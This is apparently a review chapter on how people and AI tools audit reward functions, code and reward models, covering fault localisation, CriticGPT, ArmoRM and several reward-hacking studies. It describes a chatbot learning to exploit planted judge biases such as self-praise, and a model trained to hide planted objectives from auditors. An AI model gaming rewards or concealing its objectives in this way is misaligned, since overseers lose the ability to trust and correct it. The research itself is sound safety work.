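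An auditor of a reward function already knows to look for flaws, so a general warning might add little. "Check this reward function" is a vague request, like "review the code". Asking the auditor to find ways for the robot to score highly without cleaning the room would be closer to the request that helped in the 2022 experiment, but whoever asks has to know about that kind of flaw already.

### An AI auditor under different instructions

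AI models increasingly do this kind of reading, and experimenters can have a model read the same code many times under different instructions. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested models as auditors of short Python functions written by another AI model. The auditor saw a description of what each function should do and a set of tests that every function had passed. On a second set of tests, which the auditor couldn't see, 110 functions failed and 150 passed. Dong counted a function as flagged if any reading reported a problem serious enough to block it.

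The main auditor was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. It flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but over those eight readings it also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions. Eight independent readings, each with a 10.7% chance of catching any given fault, would have caught about 60% of the faults, so the auditor, like Panko's students, kept missing the same errors.

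Dong's figures also allow a calculation of sensitivity, the d′ introduced earlier:

| Auditor | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main auditor, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| Three model families, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 0.31 |
| A model set to reason at length, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 0.79 |

The 20 combined readings caught more faults than the eight, but they were no better at telling faulty functions from correct ones. The model that reasoned at length may have been better at telling them apart, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure.

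Dong then added one sentence to the auditor's instructions, telling it to find what the visible tests didn't cover. On a subset of 56 faulty functions, the auditor flagged 25 in a single reading, up from 10. In a larger comparison, this instruction raised detection by 31 percentage points and false flags by 21 points, so part of the gain came from the auditor flagging functions more readily, whether or not they were faulty.

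Dong also changed the instructions for auditing code that solved steps of scientific problems. The original instructions described the whole problem, and the auditor flagged some correct code for not solving all of it. When the instructions named the step that the code was supposed to perform, flags on correct code fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, while detection of faulty code fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. That raised d′ from 0.67 to 0.97, so the auditor was probably better at telling faulty code from correct code once it was told what the code was for. Some of the benchmark's tests were faulty, which makes these figures less certain.

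The code was equally readable before and after each change, yet the auditor's performance depended heavily on what its instructions told it to find.

Models from the first three families missed 57 of the 110 faulty Python functions in every reading. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the description didn't make clear what the function should have done. This explanation is tentative, because one rater was the agent that had run the experiments and the raters made the judgement after seeing the results. But an auditor of the five-line reward function would face the same difficulty if nobody had told it that the robot should avoid the furniture.

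## Programmers given tools that point to the fault

If people miss faults because they don't know where to look, a tool that points to the right line should help. Software researchers have built such tools for decades, and some have tested them with programmers. These experiments help separate the difficulty of finding the faulty line from the difficulty of recognising that it is faulty.

### Scoring lines by the tests that run them

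The most studied method, *statistical fault localisation*, needs a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. Software records which lines run during each test. As Ang, Perez and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques*, a line that runs mostly in failing tests gets a high suspiciousness score, and a line that runs mostly in passing tests gets a low one. A popular version called Tarantula uses the formula

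$$\text{suspiciousness} = \frac{f/F}{f/F + p/P}$$

where *f* of the *F* failing tests run the line, and *p* of the *P* passing tests do.

Suppose the vacuum robot's maker writes

```python
def reward(step):
    total = 1.0 * step.grams_collected
    if step.moving:
        total += 5 * step.collisions
    if step.battery_low:
        total -= 1
    return total
```

The collision line should subtract, not add. The maker has worked out the correct reward for five situations and compares each with what the function returns:

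| Test | Result | Runs the collision line | Runs the battery line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the dock | Pass | No | No |
| Cleans an open floor | Pass | Yes | No |
| Stands still, battery low | Pass | No | Yes |
| Hits a chair | Fail | Yes | No |
| Hits a chair, battery low | Fail | Yes | Yes |

Both failing tests and one of the three passing tests run the collision line, so that line scores 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The battery line scores 0.6, and the dust line, which every test runs, scores 0.5. A programmer who works down the ranked list will see the faulty line first.

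This wouldn't work on the maker's simpler reward function in the previous section, which had no conditions. Every test runs every line, so all the lines would tie at 0.5, as in any reward that is a plain weighted sum. The list also can't include a penalty that the maker forgot to write.

### Seeing the faulty line without recognising it

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave Tarantula's ranked list to graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. The main experiment had 24 participants and two programs. In the first, a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines, a bug made a square block rise when the player rotated it. The second, NanoXML, is a library of about 4,400 lines for reading XML files, and it wrongly reported that two tags didn't match. Participants had 30 minutes for each program. Half had the list for Tetris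 and the other half had it for NanoXML.

Counting both groups together, 18 people fixed Tetris and ten fixed NanoXML. These are their average times in minutes and seconds:

| | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, everyone who fixed it | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, the ten people who fixed both programs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso conclude that the list helps experts with easier faults, and an earlier trial run had also shown a benefit for Tetris. But they chose these ten people by their performance in the same experiment, which could have distorted the comparison.

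Another ten students had the list for both programs. For half of them, the researchers moved the faulty line in Tetris down from 7th place to 35th, and the one in NanoXML up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change made a significant difference, and the group with the better list for NanoXML was slower. With five people in each group, only a huge effect would have been detectable. Four of the five people with the worse Tetris list also got around the fault's low ranking by clicking the line in third place, which was in the same function as the fault.

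People jumped around the list instead of working steadily down it. More than a third of their moves skipped at least one line, and they changed direction about ten times on average. Many were looking for a line that fitted a theory they already had, such as a line that mentioned rotation.

According to the logs, ten people in the main experiment clicked on the faulty line. Only one of them stopped using the list at that point, and the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Some may have suspected the right line and wanted to rule out others, but most apparently saw the fault without recognising it. In Tetris, the fault was a wrong setting for how many orientations the square block has. Such a setting, like a weight in a reward function, can look harmless to someone who hasn't worked out how the rest of the program uses it.

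The list may also have kept people from merely hiding the fault. Without it, quite a few people changed the rotation code so that the block stopped rising, but left the wrong setting in place. Nobody who used the list to fix the fault did this.

More recent eye-tracking evidence also shows people looking at faults without recognising them. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), 21 programmers read bug reports and searched three large programs for the causes, without running the code. They gave a fully correct location in about 18% of attempts. Even when they failed, they had often looked at a faulty line, at least briefly. Those who succeeded tended to spend longer on it or return to it. Some participants did better than others throughout, so rereading may be a sign of skill rather than a cause of success. Participants'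 confidence in the location they gave correlated only modestly with its accuracy (0.32).

### Why later experiments disagreed

Two larger studies in 2016 reached opposite conclusions. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (Xie et al., 2016) gave 207 participants a choice of lines to inspect in 17 debugging tasks and found that the tool tended not to make debugging more efficient. Participants usually only skimmed the lines it pointed to, and it may have slightly weakened their ability to detect faults.

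Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, recruited 36 professionals with three or four years' experience from two Chinese software companies. Each tried to fix four real bugs from open-source projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. The researchers simulated two tools that give programmers ranked lists of suspect lines. The accurate tool always put the faulty line in the top five, and the mediocre one put it between sixth and tenth. A third group had no list.

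| | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed (of 48) | 47 | 45 | 37 |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

The differences in time were all statistically significant. About three quarters of the people with a list inspected its first five lines in order, but only a third inspected the first six in order. This could explain why moving the faulty line from 83rd place to 16th didn't help in Parnin and Orso's study, because most people would have given up on the list before reaching either place.

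The professionals also needed to do more than look at a fault to recognise it. They typically set the program to pause at the suspicious lines, ran the failing test and inspected the values. One bug came from the expression `dim / 2`, which drops the remainder when `dim` is an odd whole number. None of the three people without a list fixed it, but all three with the accurate list did, in 7 to 16 minutes. One of them had used the list to decide where to pause the program, and explained that they noticed the problem when they saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

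Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Xia and colleagues guaranteed that the fault was in the top ten, which no real tool can do. Their participants also had more to gain from a list, because they had to search large programs with only a failing test and no description of the bug. Xie and colleagues used third-year students and artificial bugs in programs of 17 to 500 lines, which left much less to search. The comparison between the accurate and mediocre lists shows that accuracy matters, but these studies can't separate the effects of the bugs from those of the participants.

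A short reward function is closer in size to the programs in Xie and colleagues' study. An auditor can easily read every line, so a tool that points to one would probably save little time. Such a tool could help more with a reward spread across thousands of lines of simulator code.

### Asking why something happened

Many of Parnin and Orso's participants wanted to know why a line was on the list and to see the values it had produced. Ko and Myers had already built a tool that offers this kind of help, the Whyline, which lets people ask why a program did or didn't do something. For example, someone can click on a rectangle on the screen and ask why it is blue. The Whyline then shows the lines of code responsible, and the person can ask further questions about those lines.

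Parnin and Orso describe an experiment in which 20 people investigated two real bugs in ArgoUML, a program of about 150,000 lines. Those who used the Whyline finished twice as fast as those who used only a traditional debugger. The Whyline follows the chain of causes from something people have noticed, whereas a ranked list gives them lines with no apparent connection. This difference is probably an important part of the Whyline's advantage, though the two tools differ in other ways too. A better display may help by itself. Ang and colleagues report that, in a 40-person experiment, a tool that drew suspicious code as a diagram saved people about nine minutes in finding a planted fault.

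With a similar tool for rewards, a person could ask why hitting the chair didn't lower the score. For the earlier reward function with no collision penalty, the tool would show that no line uses the number of collisions. That would reveal the omission, but only if the person thought to ask about the chair.

### When the tool proposes a fix

*Automated program repair* also edits the code, producing a patch that makes every test pass. A patch that passes every test can still be wrong. In the vacuum robot's reward, a patch could subtract a flat 5 points whenever the robot hits something. If the robot hits the chair once in each failing test, all five tests will pass, but the robot will lose the same 5 points for ten collisions in a step as for one.

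*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) examined how such patches affect people's own fixes. Ninety-five graduate students, software engineers and online workers worked on up to five real bugs each. For each bug, they saw the name of the faulty method (a named block of code), a high-quality patch or a low-quality one. Both patches passed the tests, and the researchers used an earlier survey of programmers to decide which was better.

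People who saw only the bug's location got 48% of their fixes right, compared with 71% for those given a high-quality patch and 33% for those given a low-quality one. The harm from low-quality patches was not quite statistically significant once Tao and colleagues adjusted for differences between bugs and participants. The type of help made little difference to how long people took.

The good patches helped most with the hardest bug, a missing condition five lines before the line that crashed. Seventy per cent of the fixes from people with the good patch were correct, and nobody else fixed the bug, even though some knew which method to look in. For another bug, the bad patch deleted the contents of a loop. It did no measurable harm, perhaps because people could see that it was too crude.

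The more recent *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024) shows how persuasive a subtler bad patch can be. In its experiment, 40 student developers each received four of nine real defects: one with no suggested patch, one with a correct patch from a repair tool, one with a deceptive patch from a repair tool, and one with the original developer's fix. The deceptive patches passed all the available tests without properly fixing the defect. The researchers warned participants that passing the tests didn't prove a fix correct, and didn't tell them where a suggestion came from.

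| Suggestion | Correct | Passed the tests but wrong | Failed a test | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Deceptive patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developer's fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(Nine attempts count in both of the last two rows because the tool's patch was the same as the developer's.)

A correct patch from a tool raised the success rate from 38% to 98%. A deceptive patch lowered it to 20%, though that drop could be due to chance. Deceptive patches also clearly increased the share of wrong fixes that passed the tests, from 15% to 68%. Many people who got no suggestion submitted nothing, which at least let others know the defect was still there.

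Participants rated the deceptive patches 6.1 out of 10 on average and the tools' correct patches 8.8. One wrote that a patch was "treating symptoms rather than disease". But most people who received a deceptive patch still submitted a wrong fix, and more experienced programmers were no better at avoiding this. People couldn't explain the defect in 75% of the attempts with a deceptive patch, compared with 30% of those with a correct one. When they didn't understand the defect, they submitted the suggested patch about three quarters of the time, whether it was right or wrong.

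Whether such a tool is worth using therefore depends on how often it is right and how much harm a wrong fix does. Eladawy and colleagues cite a report that developers at Facebook judged 48% of one repair tool's patches correct. At that rate, the results in the table imply that 57% of attempts would end in a correct fix, up from 38% with no suggestions, and 35% would end in a wrong fix that passed the tests, up from 15%. Suggestions would increase correct fixes if more than about 22% of them were right, but about 78% would have to be right to avoid increasing wrong fixes that pass. For someone approving a reward function, the 78% threshold may matter more, because a wrong fix that looks right could go straight into training.

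Other experiments with patches also had mixed results. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, told all their participants which line was faulty and gave half of them five patches, one of which was correct. The half with patches produced no more correct fixes than the other half and were no faster. In *Program Repair* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), repair tools helped 20 people fix more bugs across 160 tasks. Participants spent longer on incorrect patches but were still easily misled by them.

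### Written critiques from an AI model

An AI model can also explain possible faults in words. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT received a request and the code written in response, and attached comments to the parts it identified as faulty.

To get code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors then reviewed the code without AI help. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example.

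Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For bugs that had occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, they preferred the models' critiques 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues say the human reviewers did poorly mainly because they wrote fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The reviewers were typical of the people whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, but the researchers expected that some people could beat the models.

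CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but tended to contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust this balance. Their software generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{quality score} + k \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

where the quality score came from a reward model trained on human ratings. A larger *k* favours longer critiques. This resembles an auditor who becomes readier to flag things and so raises both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

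People working with CriticGPT started from its draft critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mainly by filtering out false alarms. This means that a flaw the critic misses may well get past the person too. McAleese and colleagues also warn that an invented bug could lead people into mistakes they wouldn't otherwise have made.

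CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, and current models are much better at programming. But the newer AI auditors in Dong's experiments still flagged many correct functions. No people checked those flags as part of the audit, so the experiments don't show how many false ones a human reader would have removed.

### Starting without a failure

Fault localisation and program repair usually need a failing test, and the Whyline needs something that looks wrong to its user. Even ordinary software often lacks a suitable test. Eladawy and colleagues cite a finding that for 90% of industrial defects, no test revealed the fault until a person had fixed it.

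If nobody has yet trained an agent on a reward function, its auditor has no misbehaviour to investigate and must first produce another kind of failure. For CARLA's driving reward, comparing a crash with a parked car produced one. Thinking of that comparison was the difficult part, and after that nobody needed a special tool to find the tiny weight on damage.

An AI critic can look for faults without first seeing a failure, so it is the most promising of these aids for an untried reward function. It still needs a description of what the code is for. CriticGPT could compare each program with the request that produced it, but the owner of a reward function may never have written down everything the agent should avoid.

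## Reward models for language models, with scores and reasons people can read

A vacuum robot's maker can at least measure dust and collisions. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a medical question, so chatbot developers train a neural network to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly. Researchers have attached readable scores or reasons to such networks in several ways, but each leaves something hidden:

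| Form | What a person can read | What stays in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | The score | Everything that led to it |
| Named sub-scores | The sub-scores and how they combine | How each sub-score and its weight came about |
| Rubric | The criteria and the score | How the judge model applied the criteria |
| Written verdict | The reasons and the score | Whether those reasons produced the score |
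| Explanation added afterwards | Another model's claims about the score | Whether the claims are true |

### From an answer to a score

A typical reward model for a chatbot is a language model with a new last layer. It reads the prompt and then the answer, in pieces of text called tokens. By the last token, it has turned everything it has read into a long list of numbers, *h*. The new layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

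$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

The vacuum robot's reward has the same form. But in a reward model built on Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, *d* is 4,096 and none of the numbers is labeled, so an auditor could read every weight and learn almost nothing.

The scale of the scores is arbitrary too. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software for looking inside reward models and compares two such models. In one, the average gap between a better and a worse answer was 4 to 10 points, depending on the quality being tested. In the other, it was 0.02 to 0.10. A score of 3 therefore means little until the auditor has seen how the same model scores other answers.

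Auditors can still find flaws from the scores alone if they choose well which answers to score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores. The scores also depended on how the question was framed, and the models scored common tokens too highly.

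### Named sub-scores

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, wanted people to be able to see such flaws directly. They were concerned about *reward hacking*, in which a chatbot learns to score highly with answers people don't want. For example, if 60% of an answer's score came from its length and 40% from its helpfulness, a reader could see the problem and remove the length part.

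The reward model ArmoRM gives each answer 19 sub-scores, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty and safety. A small second network uses the prompt to set the weight of each sub-score, and the weights add up to 1. Safety can then count for more when someone makes a dangerous request than when they ask for help with maths.

Most of the sub-scores turned out to rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

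$$R = \sum_i g_i\,(r_i - \lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}})$$

Here *r*ᵢ is a sub-score and *g*ᵢ is its weight for this prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λᵢ so that the corrected sub-score no longer correlated with verbosity across a large collection of answers.

Suppose only helpfulness and correctness have any weight, and λ is 0.5 for both. Two answers might then score as follows:

| | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
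|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Verbosity | | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total before the correction | | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| **Total after the correction** | | **0.46** | **0.55** |

A reader with only the sub-scores and weights would expect the long answer to win, but with the values of λ as well, they could work out that the short one does. Being able to work this out is a clear improvement on having a single unexplained number.

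They still couldn't see why the long answer got 0.8 for helpfulness. Each sub-score is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 unnamed numbers, with weights trained to predict ratings in existing datasets. The helpfulness score therefore predicts the rating that certain raters would have given. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores, because 200 people in the United States rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated another, using different rubrics. The sub-scores also needed a correction for length, which shows that they tracked more than their names suggest. If the raters were also susceptible to flattery, several sub-scores could reward it, and readers couldn't tell from any of the 19 names.

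Making the model more readable didn't make it less accurate. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The single-score model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6, though ArmoRM's additional training data may explain the difference. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that people could use the sub-scores to check that a reward model judges answers much as they do, but the paper did not test this with human readers.

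ArmoRM's internal computation isn't more orderly, either. In the single-score model that *reward-lens* examined, half of the gap between two answers' scores had typically formed by about 90% of the way through the network's layers. In ArmoRM, it formed earlier on average, but the depth varied much more.

### Rubrics and written verdicts

A rubric's scores depend on who or what applies it. For chatbots, a *judge model* usually applies the rubric. It is a general-purpose language model that receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and returns a score. Replacing the judge can change the reward even if the rubric stays the same.

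Some reward models also write out their reasons. *R3* (2025) presents one that accepts different rubrics and explains each score it gives. Wu distinguishes models that put the score in the text itself, such as "3 out of 5", from models with two output layers, one for a number and one for a written critique. With two output layers, the number need not follow from the critique. Even when the score is in the text, something the text doesn't mention, such as the answer's length, could have affected it, as can also happen when people mark essays.

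A written verdict can be useful even if its reasons didn't produce the score, because correctly identifying a mistake in an answer helps the reader, as the AI-written code critiques did. But someone auditing the reward model needs to know what it will reward in other answers, and the written reasons can show that only if they produced the score.

Language models often write the rubrics as well. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) reports that such rubrics can give higher scores to answers that overstep fixed limits on the evidence than to honest answers. The measured failure rate ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% across three ways of verifying the failures, even though the answers and the judge's scores were the same. So it can be hard to agree on how often a rubric fails, even when everyone can read it.

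### Testing whether an explanation matches the score

If an explanation of a score is true, changing the feature it mentions should change the score. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this as a test. A language model called the explainer reads two answers to the same prompt and writes three claims about why the reward model scored one higher. For each claim, another language model makes two small edits. It adds the claimed feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

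One claim was that the reward model gives higher scores to answers that address the question directly before giving context. The tests used two answers to the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The lower-scoring answer was a muddled paragraph about cattle, and adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The higher-scoring answer already began with this point, and moving it to the end lowered the score from 7.1 to 5.8, so the claim passed both tests.

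These are the shares of claims that passed both tests on three reward models:

| Source of the claims | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier method with a fixed list of features | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| The best version of RewardExplainer | 48% | 41% | 45% |

A change of any size in the right direction counted as a pass. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% of claims would pass both tests by chance. RewardExplainer did clearly better than that, but more than half of its claims still failed at least one test. GPT-4o's explanations were fluent and plausible, but nearly two thirds of their claims failed.

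These tests can't prove a claim true or false. A claim may fail because the edit was clumsy, or pass because the edit also changed something else. In the cattle example, the added sentence made the answer more correct as well as more direct, and the reward model may have responded to the correctness.

RewardExplainer also has an advantage in this comparison because it was trained for this kind of test and GPT-4o was not. He, Wu and colleagues first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's claims, and at that stage its best version's claims passed both tests 33% of the time on FsfairX. They then trained it to prefer claims that had passed both tests over claims that hadn't. The final results come from new pairs of answers and a different editing model, so the explainer didn't just memorise.

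An accurate explanation can still leave the reader unaware of a flaw. One prompt asked for the solution of 2*v* − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The better-scoring answer worked through steps to reach 24, and the other gave only 4, with "95%" confidence. The explainer's hypothesis was that the reward model scored step-by-step explanations higher. This passed both tests, since adding steps raised the score by 1.3 points and removing them lowered it by 3.6. So the reward model was giving points for steps that led to a wrong answer. Most readers would approve of a reward for showing the working, and would notice the problem only if they solved the equation themselves.

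He, Wu and colleagues also combined claims from 100 pairs into 15 general preferences of the RM-Mistral model. According to the list, the model favours answers that avoid unnecessary commentary, but sometimes favours padding that adds little information. Both may be true in different situations, but a reader couldn't use the list to predict which would apply to a particular answer.

No human readers took part in these tests. Language models wrote the claims, made the edits and rated the quality of both. When a language model was shown a claim and asked which answer the claim fitted better, it picked the one with the better score up to 92% of the time. This only tests whether the language model could work out which answer the reward model preferred. As in the earlier experiment with a "proxy-human" network, nobody had to judge whether that preference was good.

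The explanations did help repair the reward models. The researchers looked for claims that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with a recorded human preference. They used these claims to identify biases, such as favouring padding and polished wording, and then retrained the models on examples where the worse answer had the favoured feature. RM-Mistral's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after the same amount of ordinary training data. For Skywork, the advantage over ordinary data was only 0.4 points. The repair relied on the recorded human preferences as the standard for a good answer, because the explanations described only what the reward model favoured.

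### Training a chatbot against a biased judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric-based reward and watched what training did with them. They used two judges. The first scored each answer against a rubric in the normal way, and the second checked for a single irrelevant feature. An answer's reward was

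$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times b$$

where *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing remark, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format.

They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, separately with each bias on two tasks: following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias. Its reward kept rising while its rubric score fell or levelled off. The table shows when the exploitation began and the model's benchmark scores afterwards. The benchmark for following instructions was separate from the training data, but the health questions in training and testing both came from the same benchmark, HealthBench:

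| Feature earning the bonus | Instructions: began at step | Instructions: benchmark | Health: began at step | Health: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 31.7 | | 42.8 |
| None | | 33.3 | | 47.4 |
| Words or phrases | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Warm closing | Not exploited | | 68 | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 | Not exploited | |

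All six models ended up worse than the one trained without a bonus, and four ended up worse than before training. An auditor could have read every rubric and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the judging.

The researchers deliberately made the experiment somewhat artificial. A real judge's biases are mixed into its score, and no second judge reports them separately, so they should be harder to find. Even with the bonus reduced from 0.5 to 0.3, the model still learned to exploit the phrase bias on health questions, starting at step 133 instead of 91.

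The timing seems to depend on whether the feature already tends to appear in good answers. Early in training, answers that praised themselves were less likely than others to do the task well, and the model took more than 450 steps to start exploiting that bias. The other features were less strongly linked with failure, or not linked at all, and the model began exploiting them sooner. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that models may exploit the most natural-looking biases first. Readers are probably also least likely to question those biases.

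### Finding the start of the hacking in training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues built an AI agent that searches the answers in training logs for evidence that a model is exploiting a bias. The agent has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the model is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down when it became common.

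The agent worked with complete logs after training had finished, so the results show how accurately it dated the start of the hacking, not how soon it would have raised an alarm during training. The researchers compared its dates with the step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had passed set thresholds.

The better of two versions of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected all six cases, but were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which looked at a fixed sample of training steps one at a time, missed three of the six. Giving it the total rewards didn't reduce the number it missed. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless on its own, and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer ends that way.

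In the health run with the self-praise bonus, one version of the agent dated the hacking to within a step but mislabelled the problem as a "format template". A developer who trusted that label might have changed the wrong part of the reward. The evaluation also used only the six logs in which hacking had occurred, so it could not measure the false alarm rate.

The only people involved were the researchers. Five of them read 120 answers and judged whether a particular feature was absent, emerging or dominant, without knowing when in training each answer came from. All five gave the same label for 85 answers, and at least three agreed on every one. This shows that people can recognise a shortcut once someone has described it to them, but not that they can discover one on their own. Two researchers also used the rubrics to score answers from 24 training steps. Their scores differed from the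 first judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that judge was a reasonable reference.

The researchers suggest that human auditors could follow the agent's method by comparing answers from different stages of training instead of reading only the latest high-scoring ones. This is sensible, but they haven't tested it with any, and it works only after training has begun to go wrong.

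### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave teams of human auditors the harder task of discovering a language model's hidden objective. According to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), Marks's team trained the model on 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide these biases. Not all of the auditing teams succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

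The teams audited a language model, not a reward model, though its planted beliefs were about reward models. They had to work out what the model had learned, with no rubric or list of weights to check. The game shows that skilled people can fail to discover planted behaviour in an opaque model, but not whether a readable reward would have helped them.

Kocher and colleagues tested an automatic method on an open copy of the model. They gave the trained model and the original the same ordinary text and compared how strongly each favoured every possible next token:

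$$\Delta = \text{score in the trained model} - \text{score in the original model}$$

They then listed the tokens that training had boosted most often. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language).

These words could give auditors a useful start, but they are only clues. An auditor who saw "decimal" would still have to guess that the model believed reward models prefer numbers with decimal places. The researchers could match words to beliefs because they had the full list of 52. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers also showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, which an auditor might have had no reason to try.

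The way researchers plant a behaviour can also affect how easily auditors find it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. This training had damaged the models' ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Some had learned to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for their reasons got no explanation. Retraining the models with a different method restored much of this ability. One common tool for reading a model's internal state also improved most at recovering the rules in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

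### What people haven't been asked to do

Other recent work on reward hacking involves people less directly or not at all. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), 15 people made 150 comparisons between answers that two versions of a language model gave to medical exam questions. They tended to prefer the version trained to give better-structured, less hacked answers. But the other version had received no such training, so the preference may have had little to do with the reward. Participants also judged the answers without seeing the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which proposes a new kind of rubric to reduce reward hacking, involved no human subjects.

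None of these studies asked people to find the flaw in a reward model or rubric and compared those who could read it with those who couldn't. Wang, Hao and colleagues' biased judges would suit such an experiment well. One group would read the rubric, a second would read both the rubric and the judge's written reasons, and a third would see only a set of answers with their scores. All three groups would also need to examine some unbiased judges, so that the researchers could count false alarms. The rubric alone shouldn't help people find the planted bias, but it might make them more confident that there was none.
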